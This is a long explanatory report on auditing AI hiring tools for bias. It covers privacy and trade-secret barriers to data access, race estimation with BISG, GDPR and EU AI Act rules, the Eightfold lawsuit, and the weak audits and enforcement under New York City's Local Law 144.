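Companies have good reasons to be cautious about the requests in the middle of the table. A serious breach of the GDPR can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing a researcher usually carries no penalty. A company lawyer who advises against sharing data may therefore be sincere, even if the law would have allowed it.

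An auditor can rarely prove that a privacy objection is a pretext, but can ask for a version of the data that would address the objection. If a vendor refuses to provide 10,000 applications and then refuses to provide the number of men and women selected, privacy is probably not its main reason. No one tested Workday's privacy objection in *Mobley* this way.

### Missing demographic data

The demographic data needed for an impact ratio are often missing, as applicants' ages were in *Mobley*. US employers often invite applicants to state their race, sex and disability status, but applicants can decline. Many European employers don't ask about race.

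LinkedIn has race data for only about 6% of its US members, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, who worked at LinkedIn, warn that results from these members don't generalise to the rest, because different types of members choose to answer for different reasons.

The same problem can distort an audit of hiring. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 1,000 Black applicants, a rate of 10%. If 80 of those selected state their race but only 320 of the 900 rejected do, the selection rate among those who answered is 80 / 400, or 20%. Response rates could differ in this way if the employer asks again at the interview.

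Employers sometimes have better data on the people they hired. The ICO says that reusing these data to check a tool for bias would be more accurate than guessing, but would probably break the purpose-limitation rule. The data also omit every rejected applicant. One provider avoided both problems by giving candidates an optional survey after its game-based tests, though it had no data on those who didn't answer.

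### The EU's exception for detecting bias

An exception in the EU's AI Act lets companies use special-category data to detect and correct bias. It originally covered only vendors of "high-risk" systems, which include most software for screening applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers that use these systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

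Under Article 4a, a company may use these data only if:

- the use is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work;
- it pseudonymises the data, secures them and limits their reuse;
- only authorised people have access, and no "other parties" receive or see the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
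- it records why it needed the data.

In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity requirement, according to National Law Review. The final agreement restored it, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

The ban on access by other parties is a serious obstacle for external auditors. A vendor can match scores with applicants' ethnicity itself and publish the impact ratio, but it can't use this exception to give the matched records to a university. It is less clear whether an audit firm counts as another party if it works inside the vendor's systems and on the vendor's instructions. An auditor might obtain the records on a different legal ground, such as applicants' explicit consent.

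The deletion rule may also prevent anyone from repeating the test later. Article 4a doesn't require employers to test at all. Vendors of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to look for bias, but for hiring tools it starts only on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US auditors who don't have race data often estimate them with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Regulators have used it to check lenders, which US law generally bars from asking about race except for mortgages. The method combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

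P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given racial group. The second is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The auditor multiplies them for each group, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans.

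- Black: 0.40 × 0.0003 = 0.00012
- White: 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006
- Probability that she is Black: 0.00012 / 0.00018 ≈ 67%

The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, as Greengard and Gelman (2023) explain in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. This is often untrue. For example, Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that Asian Americans named Kim are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than in many other places. Greengard and Gelman reduce the error by adding voter records that show which surnames occur where.

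### Why accurate estimates can still hide discrimination

Suppose 300 applicants share the surname and neighbourhood in the example, and exactly 200 of them are Black, as the method predicts. A hiring tool selects 30 of the 200 Black applicants and 30 of the 100 white applicants. The selection rates are 15% and 30%, so the true impact ratio is 0.5.

An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race counts each applicant as two-thirds Black and one-third white. That attributes 40 of the 60 selections to Black applicants and 20 to white applicants, which makes both selection rates 20%. The estimated ratio is 1.0, so the auditor misses the discrimination even though every probability was correct.

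In a real audit, surnames and addresses vary, so the estimated disparity would usually shrink instead of disappearing. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) measured this shrinkage using North Carolina voters, whose race was known. The actual gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the usual method estimated 24.1.

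Their own method estimated 48.5 points. It assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. That assumption would fail if a résumé screener penalised particular names, which an auditor may want to test.

McCartan and colleagues note that the usual method can work for job applications if the auditor's estimates use all the information that influenced the decision. For a résumé screener, the auditor would need to know every feature the model used and how each one varies by race. An auditor without access to the model's inputs is unlikely to know this.

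### Other errors in the estimates

Many auditors simplify the calculation by assigning each person to the most likely group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested this on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, with a version of the method that also uses first names. That version classified 32% of Black voters as white (140,072 of 433,825).

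The resulting bias can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Using estimated rather than self-reported race raised the measured difference between Black and white voters' monthly premiums from $2.66 to $3.42, but lowered the difference for Hispanic voters from $3.55 to $3.32.

Some of the errors are especially relevant to hiring. *STRATA* (2025) cites research showing that the method often classes racial minorities in affluent areas as white, which could distort an audit of well-paid jobs. Badrinarayanan and colleagues report that it is less accurate for younger people. About 10% of people have surnames missing from the census table, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), and for them the standard method starts from national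 racial averages. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) adds that many of the missing surnames belong to minorities.

In the UK, this kind of estimation may also be unlawful. The ICO treats an ethnicity inferred from a name as special-category data, just like one the applicant reports. It found that providers often inferred ethnicity without a lawful basis or the applicant's knowledge, and that the results were not accurate enough to monitor bias. The ICO (2024) told them to collect accurate information instead.

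The American studies support the ICO's concern about accuracy, but they also show that better statistical methods can recover much of a hidden disparity. Estimated race is therefore useful for deciding which tools to investigate. Finding little disparity with estimated race is much weaker evidence that a tool is fair, because the usual method tends to understate differences.

### How privacy measures affect an audit's accuracy

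Zaccour and colleagues tested how much an audit suffers when a company reduces or disguises the data. Their cases were recidivism and health care, not hiring. One model predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers measured racial disparities in each model's predictions using complete audit data, then repeated the audit with three levels of access:

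- **Group totals:** the auditor sees how many correct and incorrect predictions the model made for each racial group.
- **Individual records with predictions:** the auditor has the model's output for each person, or can run the model to get it.
- **Individual records without predictions:** the auditor has to build a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings.

The table shows how often the reduced data gave a result within the 95% confidence interval from the complete data.

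| Change to the individual records | With predictions | Without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample cut by 70% | 68% | About the same for equally large test samples |
| 1% of key values missing, only for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
| Synthetic records replace real ones | 0–7% | 0–8% |

A result outside the interval could still lead to the right conclusion, particularly if the disparity was large. Small samples were riskier when the disparity was slight. In one recidivism test, the model was slightly biased against Black people, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 made it look biased against white people.

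Removing columns from the data caused problems when the auditor had to run the model on the remaining columns. The health-insurance audit became unreliable once just two or three of the less important features were removed. When the data already included the model's predictions, removing other columns did not change the measured disparity. A vendor can therefore withhold career histories and still support an accurate impact ratio by supplying each applicant's score, decision and group.

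Group totals worked well even after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals, a technique called differential privacy. With 1,000 people, noise that typically changed each count by about two was unlikely to mislead the auditor. That much noise would barely affect a comparison of 270 selections with 180, but it could make a comparison of five with three unreliable. Totals also can't show an auditor how recruiters labelled particular applicants.

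Synthetic data, which consists of artificial records generated to resemble real ones, performed worst. Companies may find it attractive because the records describe no actual person. But it consistently understated the disparities, and one generator made every model look fair. Article 4a requires a European vendor that wants to use real data to explain why synthetic data would not be enough, and this finding could help it do so.

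Hiring audits would probably be harder than these tests. Zaccour and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and whether each prediction had proved correct, but hiring auditors often know neither. Data may also be missing unevenly. The researchers cite an audit of a candidate-screening system in which the pattern of missing data differed significantly between demographic groups.

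## What happens when trade-secret and privacy claims cover the same records?

Trade-secret law protects the company that holds a dataset, and privacy law protects the people in it. An auditor who asks a vendor for 10,000 scored applications may face two objections: a competitor could use the records to train a model, and they describe people who may not want anyone to know they were looking for work. Neither the vendor nor the applicants can waive both objections.

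The two objections also need different solutions. Replacing names with codes gives applicants some protection, but a competitor could train on coded records just as easily. A ban on commercial use would protect the vendor's investment, but the auditor's staff might still recognise someone they know.

The claims conflict when an applicant asks for her own records. Privacy law often gives people a right to see data about themselves, so it supports disclosure, which leaves trade secrecy as the vendor's main objection.

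### Aptitude tests at Detroit Edison

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979) dealt with both claims in a dispute over aptitude tests. In 1971 the utility company Detroit Edison invited staff at its plant in Monroe, Michigan, to apply for six jobs maintaining instruments. All ten applicants from the local bargaining unit scored below the pass mark, and the company filled the jobs with people from outside the unit. The union challenged the rejections under its contract, which required promotion by seniority unless the candidates' abilities differed significantly.

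US labour law requires employers to give unions relevant information for such disputes. The company supplied its validation studies, a consultant's report, sample questions, details of the scoring and a list of scores without names. It withheld the actual questions, the answer sheets and the names that went with the scores. It offered to show the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist chosen by the union, and to release the score of any employee who signed a waiver. The union rejected both offers. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, ordered the company to give all the withheld material directly to the union. The order required the union to keep the questions from future test-takers.

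The Supreme Court ruled for the company on both issues, for different reasons. A 5–4 majority wanted to keep the test questions secret because the company had spent time and money validating the tests, which would no longer measure aptitude if candidates could prepare. It also doubted that a court could punish the union for leaking the questions, because the union had not been a party to the case that enforced the NLRB's order.

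On the scores, a 6–3 majority wanted to protect the employees. The company had presented evidence that some low scorers had left after earlier disclosures led to harassment. The majority thought asking the ten applicants for consent would be a minimal burden and saw no evidence that the company had invented its confidentiality concern to frustrate the union. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit as *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*, the court refused to enforce the disputed parts of the NLRB's order.

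Justice Byron White argued in dissent that a consent rule could hide discrimination. If some employees refused, the union might be unable to compare scores with demographic characteristics and find a pattern of bias. A list of each person's score, race and sex, without names, would have met much of his objection. But with only ten applicants, colleagues could probably have identified people from it. Such lists would work better for hiring software that scores thousands of people, and asking them all for consent would be much harder.

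The union's challenge partly succeeded even without the withheld records. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, the arbitrator used Detroit Edison's validation statistics to find that the tests predicted job performance well but that the pass mark excluded people who would probably succeed. The company had to reconsider three applicants who scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and it promoted one of them. An auditor of hiring software might likewise learn more from statistics on how scores relate to later performance than from the test questions. But Detroit Edison measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which can also be biased.

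The ruling gives external auditors no right to records, because the company's duty to disclose them came from its relationship with the union. Auditors can still consider each kind of record separately, as the Court did. They could ask a vendor to let an independent expert inspect its scoring guide and to release applicants' scores with codes in place of names. A vendor that refused every such option would have a weaker case than Detroit Edison, which had offered several.

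### The EU right to an explanation

In the EU, applicants can ask for their own records without going through a union, because Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. If a company has made an automated decision about them, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make them only in limited circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. It must then usually let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. One example in the GDPR's preamble is "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention."

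The applicant for the claims-handler job who scored 41 has a strong claim to an explanation if the employer's system automatically rejects everyone below 50. If a recruiter instead reads the top thirty applications and rejects the rest in one click, the employer can argue that a person made the decision. The applicant could reply that nobody considered her application. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. That ruling should help her, because her score is the reason the recruiter never opened her application.

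### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what a company must explain about an automated decision and what happens if it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

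An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, but CK received no further information. What she had already been told also seemed wrong, since it showed that she had very good credit. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

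The Court of Justice asked for something easier to understand:

- The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.
- The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.
- The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The company can't refuse because its system is complicated.
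- It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

The employer might explain to the claims handler that her experience and certificate raised her score and that a nine-month gap between jobs lowered it. Without the gap, she would have scored 52 and passed. She could then object that she was on parental leave during those months. But she would not learn from the explanation whether past employees with gaps had performed worse or past recruiters had disliked gaps. An auditor would need the labels to find that out.

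If a company believes that the explanation contains a trade secret or other people's data, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this rule because EU law requires a case-by-case decision, and added that protecting secrets should not lead to refusing all information.

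This procedure could also help show whether an explanation is true. If a vendor says its model's exact weights are secret, an applicant who can't see them can't check the explanation of her score herself. A judge could have an expert compare the explanation with the weights, and the applicant would learn only which factors lowered her score.

Under the ruling, companies no longer make the final decision about what is too secret to disclose, but enforcement may be slow. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, there will probably be questions about when and how companies should consult an authority, and the authorities will probably have more work. CK waited more than five years between winning her case in Austria and getting an answer from the Court of Justice. The ruling also did not settle whether she could have the list of other scores, which would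 have been the most useful item for an audit.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch judges had already limited the use of trade secrecy in disputes about work. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings* reports that the court recognised the drivers' right to their personal data and to information about the logic of automated systems for matching, fraud detection and pricing. The Ola drivers' requests included information about their "fraud probability score".

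One of the Uber cases concerned drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber had to show them the data behind its decisions because it had not shown that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the ruling more broadly, as barring companies from using trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. WageIndicator's narrower reading is closer to the approach the Court of Justice later took, which allows partial disclosure.

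The two accounts also differ on Uber's human reviewers. Eurofound reports that the court considered their reviews "only a symbolic act", but WageIndicator reports meaningful human intervention in every case. Eurofound's account fits better with the drivers' right to learn about the fraud-detection logic, since the GDPR guarantees that information mainly for automated decisions. None of these cases involved hiring, but an employer whose recruiter rejects unread applications could face the same question of whether the human review was real.

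### California's trade-secret exemption

California's new rules on automated decisions give companies more control over what they disclose. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the agency adopted the rules in July 2025 and they took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using automated decisionmaking technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it. Applicants will then be able to ask how a business used the technology to make an employment decision about them.

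Shortly before the rules became final, Coblentz Law expected them to give people access to the software's output, a summary of its logic and the factors in the decision, but to let businesses withhold trade secrets and details that could weaken their defences against fraud. A business can apply this exemption itself, whereas the Court of Justice requires the information to go to a regulator or judge first. An applicant who receives a vague summary may be unable to tell whether the missing details were really secret.

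The rules also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as National Law Review explains. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects unread applications in one click would probably not meet this standard. But a recruiter who looks at each application alongside its score might, and the applicant would then have no right to an explanation under these rules.

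### Is a match score a consumer report?

Another US route is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the vendor Eightfold in California, arguing that the Act covers its scores. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success", using their applications and other data such as social media profiles and location. It also alleges that applicants can't see or correct the results.

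The act covers more than credit. A consumer report can be any communication from a consumer reporting agency that describes someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics and is meant to help decide whether to employ them. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply these reports to others for a fee.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", as quoted by National Law Review. In April, it asked the court to dismiss the case. In July, it argued again that it is a software company that doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The case is now in federal court, and no ruling on the motion had been reported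 by early December 2026.

The word "evaluating" gives the plaintiffs a reasonable argument even if Eightfold's description of its data is accurate, because scoring an application is a way of evaluating it. But a very broad reading of the act could cover almost any software that analyses applications for an employer. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues against reading the law this broadly.

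The case also raises the question of whether training a model on other people's data makes a vendor a reporting agency. The complaint says that Eightfold's model draws on the profiles of more than a billion people, but learning from those profiles is different from collecting a file on Kistler. Guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024 favoured the plaintiffs, suggesting that collecting consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers could make a company a reporting agency. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, so it now carries little weight.

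The plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the required procedures. They don't have to show that the scores are biased, so they avoid the problem of missing group data that has held back the *Mobley* plaintiffs. Each wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000, so a class of 100,000 applicants with one violation each could claim $10 million to $100 million.

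If the plaintiffs win, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also correct factual errors, such as a missing qualification. But the act lets agencies leave risk scores and "predictors" out of the files they show people on request, and Eightfold could argue that its match scores are predictors. The act would not give applicants access to the training data.

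| Route | What an applicant could get | How it treats secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Her data and an explanation of an automated decision | A court or authority examines the alleged secret and decides what she may see |
| California's rules | The output, a summary of the logic and the factors in the decision | The business may leave out trade secrets |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | The report the employer used, and a chance to dispute errors | The agency may leave scores and predictors out of the file she requests |

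### From one applicant's file to an audit

None of these routes gives an applicant enough to audit a hiring tool. The claims handler could learn that her employment gap lowered her score by 11 points, but not how many women passed or how recruiters labelled earlier applicants with gaps. She might find evidence that the employer treated her unfairly, but if the tool disadvantages women slightly across thousands of decisions, her file could look normal.

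Applicants could learn more by requesting their files and pooling them with one auditor. The Uber drivers came close to this. According to WageIndicator, they belonged to a union supported by Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data. Pooling also avoids much of the privacy problem, because each person chooses to share her own file. *Mobley* shows that it is possible to recruit large numbers of applicants.

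However, the people who join may not be typical. Suppose 5,000 people over 40 and 5,000 younger people apply for jobs, and the employer selects 20% of each group, so the true impact ratio is 1.0. A campaign about age discrimination then asks applicants to share their files, and rejected older people are the most likely to respond.

| | Over 40 | 40 and under |
|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants who join | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
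| Rejected applicants who join | 400 of 4,000 | 200 of 4,000 |
| Selection rate among those who join | 20 / 420 = 4.8% | 20 / 220 = 9.1% |

The pooled files give an impact ratio of about 0.52, which suggests serious discrimination where there is none. An auditor would need the employer's total applicants and selections in each group to discover the mistake. Neither privacy nor trade secrecy gives the employer much reason to withhold those totals.

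Pooled files are better suited to studying how a tool treats particular facts. If the files include scores, an auditor could compare people with similar experience and see whether those with employment gaps score lower. The auditor could also check whether the company's explanations are consistent with each other. A vendor might object that hundreds of explanations together would let a competitor reconstruct its model, even if one explanation would not. The objection is plausible, and a court could respond by letting only the auditor see the combined files.

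Companies in the EU can already refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, and they may argue that an organised campaign of requests qualifies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier to refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Under such a rule, an applicant would be less likely to be refused if she asked whether the employer had used her data lawfully than if she said she wanted to help with an audit.

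Time is also a problem, because privacy law requires companies to delete data they no longer need. Suppose an employer deletes applications a year after filling a job, and the claims handler asks for an explanation in the eleventh month. The GDPR gives the employer a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. By the time it replies, it may have lawfully deleted the other applicants' files, including those of people it selected.

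She can ask the employer to keep her own data if she needs them for a legal claim, but this right does not extend to anyone else's. A court or data-protection authority might order the employer to preserve the rest. Someone would have to ask for that order before the year was up, probably without yet knowing whether the tool was biased.

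## What do the laws on hiring algorithms open to auditors?

An auditor with pooled files needs the employer's overall selection rates for comparison. New York City's law requires some employers to publish those rates, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the training data. The EU's AI Act will let regulators inspect training data and labels, but they will have to keep what they see confidential. Neither law gives university researchers the right to inspect a vendor's files.

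| Law | Who may inspect | Which records | Training data and labels | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hired auditor; the public sees a summary | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Not required | The public sees only group figures |
| EU AI Act (hiring tools from 2 December 2027) | National regulators | Technical documentation, datasets and, as a last resort, source code | Included | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
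| California's civil-rights rules | Investigators and litigants who can demand records | Applications, selection criteria and automated-decision data, kept for four years | Included if used to build or customise a tool for a particular employer | Protective orders and similar limits |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Applicants, from October 2027 | A notice about the tool and the data it uses | Not among the main disclosures | Applicants get a description, not the records |

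### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The required test covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it would not have helped with the age claims in *Mobley*.

Whether the law applies depends on how an employer uses the tool. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 60% of its decision on a résumé score therefore needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same software and bases 30% of its decision on the score and 70% on a recruiter's rating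 does not.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios. For a tool that scores them, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the overall median. The auditor must report results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and rate.

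An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.0, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men.

- Men interviewed: 15 / 100 = 15%
- Women interviewed: 5 / 100 = 5%
- Impact ratio for interviews: 5 / 15 ≈ 0.33

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, though this is based on only 12 applicants. The law would let an employer publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

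### Historical data and test data

Audits must normally use historical data, which the rule defines as data collected while employers were using the tool. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it has contributed its own data to the audit or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, defined as any other data. The published summary must then include the reason for using test data and the data's source.

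Combining employers' data can hide disparities. Suppose a tool for one job selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, and a tool for another selects 15 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined data show 45 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women selected, a ratio of 1.0. Bommasani and colleagues found such hidden disparities in real applications, and they note that the city's guidance appears to recommend combining data this way.

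The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also say how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Employers outside New York can usually keep these totals private.

New York City's rule doesn't require the auditor to look at training data or labels. Under the New York City Administrative Code (2021), an audit is "not limited to" testing for disparate impact, so an auditor could ask for the data and labels, but the audit would still comply if the vendor refused. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

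Applicants can ask for the type and source of the data "collected for" the tool. That phrase most naturally means the information the tool uses about them, such as a résumé or a video, rather than the past records used to train the model.

### A search of 391 employers

In late 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid work.

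The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer whose report the students could not find might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have hidden the report. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no visible report is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

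Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The researchers put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they found were below 0.8. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish, but the study could not establish this.

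### What 116 audits reported

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if any of them is low. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

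Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the data source for the rest. In some audits that used test data, the applicants' scores were computer-generated random numbers. Random scores will usually produce similar results for every group, whether or not the real tool is biased.

The historical data had a different problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If A members of a group are known to have applied, S of them were selected, and X applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

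S / (A + X) ≤ selection rate ≤ (S + X) / (A + X)

Suppose an audit includes 100 women, of whom the tool selected 45, and the selection rate for men is 50%. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. There are also 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

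Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published impact ratios could really have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The 28% seems more realistic, but it is also only a rough estimate, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer.

Readers often could not connect an audit to a particular use of a tool. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job. Several employers posted identical figures for HireVue tools, probably because the figures came from the same analysis. Some employers and auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so a reader who had not saved the old audit could not compare the two.

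### HackerRank's webcam audit

HackerRank's audit shows how missing demographic data can lead to a test that provides little information about real applicants. HackerRank sells coding tests, and one of its tools uses webcam images to detect possible cheating. It flags a candidate if, for example, no face appears in 90% of the images. A recruiter can then review the images and decide whether to advance the candidate.

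BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) says that HackerRank had no self-declared demographic data from the tool's past use. HackerRank therefore tested the tool on FairFace, a public collection of photographs from Flickr labelled by race and sex, and BABL AI reviewed the work. The tool flagged nobody, so every group had a selection rate of 100% and an impact ratio of 1.0, and BABL AI gave the audit an overall "PASS".

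The test checks only whether the tool fails to find the faces of some racial groups in ordinary photographs. It doesn't cover candidates who sit in badly lit rooms or share a home with relatives who walk past the camera. The sample size is also unclear. HackerRank said it used 100 images per category, which would be at most 1,400 images for seven racial groups and two sexes, but the results list 28,000.

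BABL AI warned that the quantity and quality of the test data were limited, and said that the audit did not certify the tool as free of bias. But an applicant who saw only the word "PASS" and a column of perfect ratios could easily think it did.

### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

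The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department took its list of companies from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it looked only at employers that had published something.

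Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law does allow the department to enforce it proactively. The department's review of the 32 companies supports the Comptroller's view, at least for checking published audits.

The department replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out these audits, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. However, DLA Piper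 reports the same main findings.

DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing audits. A review could correct mistakes before publication, but privilege could also keep an unfavourable result from applicants, as in *Mobley*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

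### Training data under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the only law discussed here that clearly requires vendors to examine and document their training data and lets a regulator check it. The 2026 amendments postponed its duties for hiring tools until 2 December 2027, so regulators can't yet use the powers described below on those tools.

Article 10 requires a vendor that trains a model to know where its data came from and how it labelled and cleaned them. The vendor must also state what the data are supposed to measure, look for biases that could lead to discrimination and identify gaps. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people the tool will assess. These rules cover most of the faults that an auditor can't tell apart using an impact ratio, such as biased labels and missing groups.

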